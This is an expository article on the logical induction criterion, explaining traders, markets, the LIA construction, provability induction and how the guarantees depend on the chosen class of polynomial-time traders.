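# How the logical induction criterion depends on the class of traders

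## The logical induction criterion and its traders

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed the theory by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited money against them while risking only a limited amount. The criterion applies only to traders who can work out their orders in polynomial time, which is the usual standard for feasible computation in computer science.

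The prices must eventually reflect any pattern that a trader in the class could notice and bet on. A pattern that takes more computation to notice than these traders can use may not affect the prices until too late to be useful. What logical induction guarantees therefore depends on which traders are in the class.

### Doubt about what one could compute

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking the reader for the 10^100th digit of π. Hardly anyone can do better than to assign a probability of about 1/10 to each of the ten digits. This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight because enough thinking would resolve it.

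Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to assign a probability of about 1/10 to the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then φ is a theorem, so everything implies it, including 1+1=2, and φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, so the probability of φ must be 0. A reasoner who obeys the law therefore has to know whether the digit is a 7.

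The statistician Leonard Savage complained in the 1960s that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking answered that the difficulty applies to every kind of logical consequence. One natural repair is to require that B be at least as probable as A only once someone has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open the original question of what the probabilities should be before then.

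More computation does not solve the problem either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic that obey the usual law of addition and give every theorem probability 1. No program can compute such probabilities. At best, they are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that converges on the right value, but no one can tell at any point how close the guesses are. Mercier and colleagues regard this kind of convergence as useless to finite beings.

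Logical induction aims to set a standard for guessing well about sentences that have not yet been proved. Getting the prices right in the limit is easy, at least for theorems. A procedure can price every sentence at 0, search through all possible proofs one after another, and raise a sentence's price to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, every theorem has price 1 and every other sentence has price 0. But this procedure never raises a price before it finds a proof, whereas mathematicians often become confident in a sentence before they can prove it.

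### Markets, proofs and worlds

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, …, one for each day. P_n(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Whoever posts the prices must buy and sell at them.

The days separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n, the reasoner fills in column n using what it has learned by then.

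A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that publishes a growing finite set of proved sentences, written D_n for the set as of day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The process is slow, and good prices should reflect its results before it publishes them.

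Judging how a trader is doing on a given day requires considering which sentences might still turn out to be true. A *plausible world* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if") and everything the deductive process has published so far. No plausible world makes both φ and its negation true. But early on, some plausible worlds make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and an 8, or make 1+1=2 false, because the connectives alone do not exclude these things and the deductive process has not yet ruled them out. The definition is deliberately weak so that, given finitely many sentences and a finite D_n, one can use truth tables to check which combinations remain open. Requiring consistency with all of arithmetic would bring back the omniscience that the theory is meant to do without.

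### Traders and their orders

A *trader* is a rule that outputs an order to buy and sell sentences for each day n. For example, an order might be to buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 shares of ψ. If φ is priced at 40 cents and ψ at 30 cents, the trader pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, for a net payment of 60 cents. Every order is worth exactly zero at that day's prices, because the value of the shares offsets the cash paid or received. The trader can therefore profit only from later changes in the value of the shares.

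The size of an order may depend on all prices through day n, but the dependence has to be *continuous*, meaning that a small change in prices may change the order only a little. A trader who wants to buy φ below 90 cents cannot switch abruptly from buying nothing to buying a full share. The trader could instead increase the order gradually, from nothing at 90 cents to half a share at 89 cents and a full share at 88 cents or less. Formally, traders build their orders from past and present prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that can never divide by zero.

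A trader's orders must change continuously with prices because the orders and prices of day n depend on each other. Consider a liar sentence, one that is true exactly when the market prices it below 50 cents on day n. A trader that could switch abruptly would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, so it would trade at every price. If its order changes continuously from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

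Traders need not hold opinions about mathematics. Suppose φ is priced at 40 cents and its double negation at 50 cents. A trader who buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of its double negation takes in one cent, and the two holdings cancel in every plausible world, since both sentences are true or both are false. This trade corrects an error in the prices and does not depend on what φ is about. In most schemes for pooling expert advice, by contrast, each expert has to make predictions.

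### What it is to exploit a market

For a world W, let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative. The trader's net worth in W after day n is then the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences φ, of

T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

The trader's net worth on day n in a world W is what the shares it has bought so far are worth in W, minus what it paid for them. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above.

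Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader who buys one share every day. Here t is the day on which the deductive process publishes the sentence, with t = 11 as a numerical example.

| End of day | Paid so far | Net worth where "1+1=2" is false | Net worth where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
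| 10 | $5.00 | −$5.00 | $5.00 |
| 11 | $5.50 | no such world is plausible | $5.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | no such world is plausible | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | no such world is plausible | $500.00 |

Through day 10, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and the shares are worthless there. The trader's worst-case net worth therefore falls by 50 cents a day, reaching −$5. On day 11 those worlds are ruled out. Every share the trader has bought is now worth $1 in all the remaining worlds, a gain of 50 cents per share. The trader exploits the market because its net worth grows without bound but never falls below −$5, or −(t−1)/2 dollars if the worlds are ruled out on day t.

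The floor can be very low, but there has to be one. If the deductive process had taken a million days, the trader would at one point have been down nearly half a million dollars in the worst plausible world, and this would still count as a bounded risk. If the trader instead buys, at the same price, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible forever. The best case then rises and the worst case falls by 50 cents a day, so the trader does not exploit the market. Its heavy betting is no evidence against the prices, because the sentence is never settled.

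A trader can still profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world. The holdings are then worth at least $10, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of at least $5. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this without limit.

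### The criterion and its parameter

We have not yet specified which traders a market must withstand. We call this set the *trader class*, C. A market is an *inductor against C* relative to a given deductive process if no trader in C exploits it relative to that process.

If C is empty, any prices meet the criterion. Suppose instead that C contains a single trader, who buys a share of "1+1=2" every day. Once that sentence has been published, the trader gains the difference between $1 and the price paid for each share. The market withstands this trader exactly when those differences add up to a finite amount, so the price of "1+1=2" must approach $1 fairly quickly. All other prices can be arbitrary. Enlarging C can only make the standard stricter, because a market that withstands a class of traders also withstands every smaller class inside it.

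Garrabrant and colleagues take C to be the set of all *efficiently computable* traders, those that produce their order for day n in time polynomial in n. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no such trader exploits it. The criterion loosens an old test of rationality, under which no bettor should be able to guarantee a profit against a person's betting odds. The new test includes only bettors with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for every deductive process, computes a market meeting the criterion.

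Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the work, that choosing polynomial time for C is not crucial to the definition. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still states the criterion with polynomial-time traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which tests the stated probabilities of language models for guaranteed losses, makes the class an explicit setting. It defines "bounded trader classes" and measures how much profit remains for a bettor restricted in this way.

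### How much time a trader has

A trader runs in *linear* time if it always produces its order for day n within some fixed multiple of n steps. It runs in *polynomial* time if it does so within a fixed multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *Exponential* time means a number of steps such as 2^n, which doubles each day.

| Day n | n steps | n² steps | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
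| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 10^15 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | about 10^30 |

On day n = 100, a machine that takes a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but 2^n steps would take it about 40 trillion years.

A polynomial-time trader can still be slow. The class includes a trader that needs n^100 steps on day n, which is 10^100 steps by day 10. The exponential 2^n overtakes n^100 only around day 1,000. Each trader in the class may have a different polynomial, so no single time limit covers them all.

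A trader's time budget grows with the day number n rather than with the number of digits in n. Computer scientists usually measure time by the number of digits, which would give a much smaller budget. On day 1,000,000, the square of the number of digits is 49 steps, while the square of the day number is a trillion. On day n, a trader can therefore test whether n is prime by dividing it by every smaller number above 1, since that takes fewer than n divisions. Garrabrant and colleagues express this way of measuring time by saying that the program receives n in unary, as a row of n strokes.

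The trader's time limit applies only to writing its order. The order is a formula in which the prices appear as unknowns (for example, "buy a number of shares of φ equal to yesterday's price minus today's price"), so the trader never has to compute a price. The time that the deductive process spends on proofs doesn't count toward the limit either.

### How a trader forces prices to improve

A simple consequence of the criterion is a theorem called *provability induction*. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be a sequence of theorems, and suppose that a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. Then in any logical inductor, P_n(φ_n), the price of φ_n on day n, tends to 1 as n grows. If the sentences are refutable instead, it tends to 0. So for any margin of error, there is a day after which the price of φ_n on day n stays within that margin of the correct value, however long the proof or refutation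 of φ_n is and however much later the deductive process publishes the result. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as assigning the right probabilities *in a timely manner*.

*Logical Induction* gives the example of a computer program that takes a number n and always returns 0, 1 or 2, but whose running time grows very fast with n. The example assumes that no proof exists that the program does this for every n, though for each particular n one can prove it by running the program to the end. The sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is short and quick to write down. So from some day on, a logical inductor prices the nth such sentence close to $1 on day n, perhaps long before the program has finished on that input.

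To see why, suppose a market fails to do this. Then for some gap, say ten cents, the price of φ_n on day n is 90 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader should be able to profit from that, and the obvious plan is to buy φ_n on each of those days.

The obvious plan, buying one share of φ_n on each day n, fails. Suppose φ_n always costs 90 cents on day n and the deductive process publishes it on day 10^n. By the end of day 1,000, the trader has spent $900 on 1,000 shares, and only three of the sentences have been published. In the worst plausible world, the other 997 shares are worthless and the trader is down $897. By the end of day 1,000,000, the worst-case loss is $899,994. These losses grow without bound, so the trader does not exploit the market, even though every share cost less than the $1 it will eventually be worth.

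The remedy is patience. The trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process has settled it, and only then buys again:

- on day 1 the trader buys φ_1 for 90 cents, and on day 10 the share is worth $1 for certain;
- on day 10 the trader buys φ_10, and the proof arrives on day ten billion;
- on day ten billion the trader buys again, and so on.

The trader never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it gains ten cents each round. The rounds are extremely long, but there are infinitely many of them, so its profit grows without bound. The trader therefore exploits the market, which means the market is not a logical inductor.

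The sketch needs two more details to become a proof. First, orders must be continuous, so the trader buys fractions of shares that shrink to zero as the price approaches the cut-off, and keeps its total unsettled holdings at or below one share. Second, the trader must run in polynomial time, but checking whether the deductive process has settled an old sentence might be slow. On day n the trader therefore spends at most n steps on each check and treats the share as unsettled if the check has not finished. For every theorem, a check eventually confirms that the sentence has been settled, and a late answer only delays the trader.

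The theorem sets no limit on how long the prices may take to become good. The trader above needs ten billion days to make 20 cents, and a market could misprice the sequence for all that time and still be a logical inductor, provided it improves later. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to keep the proofs simple and that a better-designed one would profit faster. Checking the nth sentence on day n is less restrictive than it looks, because the even-numbered sentences φ_2, φ_4, φ_6 and so on also form a sequence that a program can write down in polynomial time. The price of φ_2n is therefore near 1 by day n too, and so is the price of the sentence numbered n².

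For every sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, the class C contains a trader that buys that sequence, whether or not its sentences are true. Most of these traders lose their stake. The criterion requires only that none of them exploits the market, and a trader that buys a sequence of theorems will exploit it unless the prices rise. The existence in C of a trader that buys the φ_n is therefore enough to make their prices rise, and nobody has to know beforehand that the φ_n are theorems.

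The trader must be able to write the sentences down quickly, but it does not need to decide them, because the deductive process does that later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the sequence of sentences to the output of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs, and the market to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of them to start trusting the rest.

The theorem does not apply when the sequence of true sentences is itself too hard to generate. Take the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing those digits is infeasible. The sentence "The nth of these digits is a 7" is easy to write down for every n, but it is true only for some n. Naming the correct digit each time would give a sequence of theorems that are just as short, but a trader would have to compute the digits to generate it, and as far as anyone can tell no polynomial-time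 trader can.

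## How a logical inductor is built from a list of traders

Provability induction holds for every logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm, LIA, that computes one. LIA simulates the traders in the class C and each day sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Of its four parts, only the list of traders depends on the choice of C. The other three are a Budgeter that limits what each trader can lose, a TradingFirm that adds up the traders' orders, and a MarketMaker that sets the prices.

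### Listing the traders

To simulate the polynomial-time traders, LIA needs a list of them. They can't be picked out from the list of all programs, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program always finishes in polynomial time. The standard solution is to run every program under a polynomial time limit.

LIA uses a list (M_1, f_1), (M_2, f_2), and so on, of all pairs of a program and a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. To get the kth trader's order for day n, LIA runs M_k on the input n for at most f_k(n) steps. If M_k finishes within that limit and outputs a valid order, the trader places that order. Otherwise, the trader does not trade that day.

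Every trader on this list is efficiently computable, because its clock stops the program after a polynomial number of steps. Every efficiently computable trader is also on the list, since it has a program and a polynomial that bounds its running time, and the list includes every such pair. Suppose a trader's program takes n² steps on day n. With the clock 10n, it trades normally through day 10 and never again, but with the clock n² + 1, it trades every day. Both pairs are on the list, along with infinitely many useless ones, and the construction works without separating them.

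The kth trader starts on day k, so that LIA has to handle only n traders on day n. A late start does not prevent a trader from exploiting a market. The trader misses only finitely many orders, which could have earned at most a fixed sum, so missing them does not change whether its gains are bounded.

### Giving each trader a budget

Adding all the orders together now and setting prices at which the total makes no money would not be enough, because one trader's losses can hide another's gains. If one trader gains 10 cents a day forever and another loses $1 a day forever, their joint account falls by 90 cents a day. LIA could keep the joint account from growing and still go on losing money to the first trader.

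The Budgeter prevents this. It takes a trader and a whole number b, and returns a modified trader that is never more than b dollars down in any plausible world. If the original trader's net worth has already been −b or lower in some plausible world on an earlier day, the modified trader stops for good. Otherwise it places the original order, scaled down where necessary. Let V(W) be the trader's net worth so far in the world W, and L(W) the amount that today's order would lose there. The Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

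1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + V(W))).

For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $3 has already lost $2 in some plausible world and wants to buy four shares, at 50 cents each, of a sentence that is false in that world. The order could lose another $2, but only $1 of the budget is left, so the trader buys only two shares. The scaling factor depends on today's prices because the possible loss does, but the dependence is continuous, so the scaled order is still valid.

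The trader from the earlier example, who buys a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, is down $5 just before the proof arrives on day 11. With a budget of $3, it stops after day 6 with six shares and can never gain more than $3. A budget of $6 doesn't change its trades, so it still exploits the market. In general, a trader that exploits a market has a limit to its losses, and any budget above that limit leaves its trades unchanged. Since nobody can know the limit in advance, LIA runs each trader with every budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on.

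The Budgeter is also the part of LIA that uses the deductive process. After day 10, the trader with a budget of $6 can risk only $1 more. After day 11, it can risk $11.50, because the proof has ruled out the worlds in which its shares were worthless. Traders that buy theorems before the proofs appear can therefore place larger orders later and have more influence on prices. The MarketMaker never uses the deductive process, although a trader's program may run it.

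The Budgeter works for any trader, fast or slow, whose orders LIA can compute. The modified trader may be far slower than the original, since computing the scaling factor requires checking all plausible worlds. This doesn't matter, because only the original has to belong to C.

### Adding up the orders

The TradingFirm combines all these budgeted traders into a single trader. It multiplies the order of the kth trader with budget b by the weight 2^(−k−b) and adds the results.

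The weights keep the firm's possible losses finite. A trader with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader on the list exploits the market, the firm does too, because for some budget that trader's gains are unlimited. The firm receives a fixed positive fraction of those gains, and all the other budgeted traders together can lose the firm at most $2.

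The sum has infinitely many terms because there are infinitely many budgets, but LIA can compute it in finite time. On day n, only the first n traders are active. For each of them, LIA can compute an upper limit on the trader's possible losses by that day, whatever the prices. Budgets above that limit leave the trader's orders unchanged, so LIA can add up all the copies with those budgets in one step.

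### Setting the prices

The remaining step is to find prices that a single trader, the firm, cannot exploit. To do this, the MarketMaker searches each day for prices at which the firm's order can gain almost nothing.

Suppose a firm is made up of two traders that both trade the sentence φ. At price p, the first orders 0.8 − p shares, so it buys when φ costs less than 80 cents and sells when it costs more. The second orders 3(0.4 − p) shares, so it switches from buying to selling at 40 cents, and its order changes three times as much for the same change in price. To keep the numbers simple, we assume these orders are already weighted.

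| Price of φ | First trader's order | Second trader's order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 40 cents | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 cents | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 60 cents | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 80 cents | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

At 50 cents, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the firm's total order is zero. If φ is true, the first trader gains 15 cents and the second loses 15 cents. If φ is false, the gain and loss are reversed. The firm breaks even in both cases. The price is a weighted average of 80 and 40 cents, with the second trader given three times the weight of the first.

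Sometimes no price makes the total order zero. For example, a firm that buys one share of φ at any price will still buy it at $1. But a share bought for $1 can't make a profit, because it is never worth more than that, and a share sold for $0 can't make a profit either, because it is never worth less. So it is enough to find prices at which the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0.

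To show that such prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. The new price of each sentence is the old price plus the number of shares the firm would order at the old prices, cut off at 0 and 1. Fletcher (2017) explains in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* that the rule raises a price if the firm would buy and lowers it if the firm would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the rule works because if it leaves a price unchanged, the firm either doesn't trade that sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0.

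*Brouwer's fixed point theorem* guarantees that the adjustment rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. According to the theorem, any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. A list of prices for the sentences that the firm trades on day n is a point in such a cube, with one dimension for each sentence. The adjustment rule is continuous because the traders' orders are. With a single sentence, the rule's graph is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the new price equals the old.

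The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prices, and applying the rule repeatedly may not find them. In the example, starting from 40 cents, the rule gives 80 cents, then 0, then $1, and then alternates between 0 and $1 forever. The MarketMaker instead goes through all possible lists of fractions one by one. The right prices might not be fractions, so on day n it stops at the first list at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. A list close enough to the fixed point always passes, so the search ends.

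On day 5 the firm may gain at most 1/32 of a dollar, or about 3.1 cents. If the price of φ is 51 cents, the firm sells 0.04 shares for about 2 cents, which it keeps if φ is false. The MarketMaker would therefore accept this price. It would reject 52 cents, at which the firm could gain about 4.2 cents. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so the MarketMaker would reject 51 cents as well.

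To test a list of prices, the MarketMaker has to look at only the sentences that the firm trades that day, which can be true or false in finitely many combinations. It checks every combination, including those that the deductive process has already ruled out. It works against any trader whose orders a program can compute, so this part of LIA doesn't depend on C either.

### Why no trader on the list can win

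The firm gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3, and so on. Its total gain therefore stays below $1 in every world. If some trader in C exploited the prices, the firm would exploit them too, and its gains would have no upper bound. So no trader in C exploits LIA's prices.

The same figures limit how much any one trader can gain. The firm gains less than $1, and the other traders lose at most $2 of its money, so the kth trader with budget b contributes less than $3. Since its weight is 2^(−k−b), its own gain is less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $6, the limit is $196,608. If this is the trader who gains 50 cents a day on "1+1=2", the argument alone would allow LIA to misprice that sentence for more than a thousand years. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is above 10^32 dollars. LIA eventually stops losing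 money to a trader wherever it is on the list, but the trader's place greatly affects how soon this is certain to happen.

### What the proof requires of the class

The proof uses only one fact about polynomial-time traders, which is that a program can list them. Given k and n, the program always finishes and returns the kth trader's order for day n, and every trader in C is somewhere on its list. The clocks ensure that the program always finishes. They must be computable so that LIA can determine when to cut a trader off, but the proof doesn't require them to be polynomials.

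Replacing the polynomials with fixed multiples of n gives an inductor against the linear-time traders. Using clocks such as 2^n, 2^(2n) and 2^(3n) gives one against the exponential-time traders. The Budgeter, the TradingFirm and the MarketMaker stay the same. The list can also contain traders from outside C, in which case those traders cannot exploit the market either. The construction fails only for classes that no such program can list, such as the class of all computable traders.

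When Garrabrant and colleagues define efficient computability, they remark that their framework is "not wedded to this definition". Stricter limits on the traders' time would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and looser limits would give smarter ones that run more slowly. They chose polynomial time because it "has some closure properties that are convenient for our purposes". For instance, a trader that runs a polynomial-time check on each of n old sentences still runs in polynomial time, but one that runs n linear-time checks may take more than linear time. They later write that the framework "would work just as well" with linear-time traders, although the resulting market would lack some of the properties they prove. A follow-up, *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, calls the use of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and defines an exponential-time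 inductor by changing only the traders' time limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that orders could also be simpler functions of the prices or come from a larger family of functions. Traders could buy and sell things other than mathematical sentences, such as the bits of a webcam image, in which case the market would learn to predict the video. But orders have to remain continuous in the prices, or nearly so, because otherwise Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply.

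*Bounded oracle induction* describes a related construction in which the traders' time limit is a parameter. Traders have f(t) steps on day t, where f can be almost any computable function that keeps increasing and stays above t. Much of the construction is the same as LIA's: a late or invalid output counts as no trade, a budget of b has weight 2^(−b), and the proof goes from trader to budgeted trader to firm. The prices, however, come from a hypothetical device called a *bounded reflective oracle* instead of a brute-force search. Given a program with limited running time, the oracle determines whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above or below a given value, even if the program itself calls the oracle. No trader that runs in fewer than f(t) steps exploits the resulting prices. It is less clear whether the prices have all the good properties of a logical inductor, because a trader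 in this setting can lose at most $1 a day, and the paper leaves this as a conjecture.

### How long LIA takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time, which they describe as "underspecified". It depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the order in which the MarketMaker tries fractions, and their definition fixes neither. They are clear that LIA is very slow, however, and elsewhere call its running time "abysmal".

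Much of the computation goes into the search for prices. If the firm trades 20 sentences on some day, there are about a million ways for them to be true or false, and the MarketMaker may have to check all of these for each list of prices it tries. Even if prices came only in whole cents, there would be about 10^40 lists to try. Prices have to become much more precise than that as the days go by, since the firm's permitted gain halves every day. The number of sentences grows too, because a new trader joins each day and the old ones can run for longer to produce their orders.

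A second limit concerns how many days prices take to become accurate, and a faster algorithm would not remove it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no program can compute a deadline after which a given theorem's price stays within any chosen distance of $1. If a program could, one could use it to decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem, by searching for a proof of φ while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles below $1 and eventually misses a deadline. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so the deadlines can't be computable.

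There should be a trade-off between how long a market takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices need to become accurate, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open what it is. They also suggest a more practical experiment that would use a narrow subject, a limited set of constant- and linear-time traders, and a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find prices that nearly balance the traders' orders. Here the trader class would be chosen to keep the computation small. They did not test whether such a system would learn logical patterns well.

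### Every inductor is a market of its traders

LIA gets its prices by simulating traders, but a program might satisfy the logical induction criterion by finding unexploited prices in some other way. One can still describe that program's prices as those of a market in which every trader in C takes part.

This market has one other participant, who takes the other side of the traders' orders. In LIA, this is the MarketMaker, which can lose up to $1 in total. Each trader in C has a positive weight and a limited budget, as in the TradingFirm, and the weighted budgets have a finite sum. The other participant's losses must also be limited. Otherwise the claim would be trivial, because a participant willing to lose any amount could balance the market at any prices.

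To prove the claim, suppose that no trader in C exploits the prices and that the further participant orders the opposite of the traders' combined order. All orders then cancel, and the participant loses whatever the traders gain. Each budgeted trader can gain only a limited amount, because either it behaves exactly like the original trader, which doesn't exploit the prices, or it reached its loss limit on some day and stopped trading. If C is finite, the traders' total gain is therefore limited, and so is the participant's loss.

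If C is infinite, this step needs more care, because infinitely many limited gains can add up to an unlimited one even when the total budget is finite. If the kth trader could gain 4^k dollars and had weight 2^(−k), it would contribute 2^k dollars, and the sum of these contributions would grow without limit. Choosing weights to suit the prices repairs the proof. If a budgeted trader can gain at most G dollars, dividing its old weight of 2^(−k−b) by 1 + G keeps its contribution below 2^(−k−b) dollars, so all the traders together gain less than $1. A program may not be able to compute these limits G, so the argument shows that a suitable market exists but doesn't provide a way to run it.

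If a participant always ordered the opposite of what the traders order, the market would balance at every price, so balance would not single out the prices the market is meant to explain. To fix this, the participant also orders P_n(φ) − p extra shares of each sentence φ that the traders trade on day n, where p is the price on offer. The orders then cancel only if p equals P_n(φ), and at that price the extra order is zero and costs nothing.

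The converse also holds. If the orders in such a market cancel every day, no trader in C can exploit its prices, because unlimited gains would have to come from other participants, whose combined losses are limited. Markets of this kind therefore produce exactly the prices that meet the criterion for C. The argument requires even less of C than LIA does, because the traders only have to be countable, as they are in any class of programs, and no program has to be able to list them.

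## Patterns that polynomial-time traders cannot make a market learn

Provability induction applies only to sequences of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down. On other sequences, a logical inductor may go on giving wrong prices forever, although each individual sentence still gets the right price in the end.

### Right in the end, wrong on the day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents per round. It would never hold more than one share, so its risk would be bounded while its profit grew without limit.

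The price of a theorem must tend to $1. If it settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process had published the theorem and then buy a share every day, gaining ten cents each time. By the same argument, the price of a refutable sentence tends to 0. So every *decidable* sentence, meaning one that the axioms either prove or refute, gets the right price in the limit. These traders need very little computing power, so this holds even for sentences that are extremely hard to decide.

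Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is a sequence of decidable sentences, and the deductive process settles φ_n on day 10^n. Until then, the market prices φ_n at 10 cents.

| Sentence | Truth value | Price of φ_n on day n | Day the sentence is settled | Price from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_1 | false | 10 cents | 10 | $0 |
| φ_2 | true | 10 cents | 100 | $1 |
| φ_3 | false | 10 cents | 1,000 | $0 |
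| φ_4 | false | 10 cents | 10,000 | $0 |

Every sentence ends up with the right price, but the price of φ_n on day n is wrong for every n. The market has the right price for only three of the first 1,000 sentences on day 1,000, and for six of the first million on day 1,000,000.

A market *learns* a sequence of decidable sentences if it gives them the right prices in a timely manner. It fails to learn the sequence if the price of φ_n on day n is wrong by at least some fixed margin, such as five cents, for infinitely many n. Finitely many errors don't count, because the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero.

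### Truth values that look random

Traders that cannot predict which sentences in a sequence are true may still detect how often the sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's prices then converge to this frequency. The theorem depends on how it defines truth values that look random to a trader.

A *selection rule* gives each day n a weight w_n between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the rule picks out an infinite subsequence, while fractional weights include sentences only partly. The theorem is about rules that a polynomial-time program can write down as formulas in the market's prices up to day n, using the same continuous operations as traders' orders. For example, a rule might give φ_n a weight of 0 if its price is 50 cents or less and 1 if it is 51 cents or more, with the weight rising steadily in between.

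Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* for a given market if, for every such rule, the weighted share of true sentences,

(w_1 t_1 + … + w_n t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n),

tends to p as n grows. No rule can then find a subsequence whose sentences are true more often or less often than the rest. The theorem on *pseudorandom frequencies* states that if a polynomial-time program can write down φ_n, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p for a logical inductor, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p.

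To see why, suppose that p is 10% but the price of φ_n on day n is 6 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader buys on those days, and its orders shrink smoothly to nothing as the price rises from 6 to 8 cents. As in the proof of provability induction, it holds at most one unsettled share in total. The sizes of its orders are formulas in the prices, and they add up to infinity, so they form a selection rule. In the long run, a tenth of the shares it buys pay $1. It spends at most 8 cents on a share that pays 10 cents on average, and its unsettled shares can cost it at most $1. Its profit therefore grows without limit, so the market is not a logical inductor. If the price is too high on infinitely many days, a trader can profit in the same way by selling.

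This trader needs the frequency p but no information about any particular sentence. Provability induction is the special case where p = 1, since a sequence of theorems has frequency 1 under every selection rule.

### Distant digits of π

The main example in *Logical Induction* is the sequence of sentences "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the usual version of the function, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out.

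Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no selection rule can find a subsequence where the share is different. The price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to 10 cents. Once the deductive process settles a digit, which may take a very long time, the price of that sentence moves to $1 or $0. A price of 10 cents on day n is therefore wrong for every sentence, but no polynomial-time trader can profit from the error.

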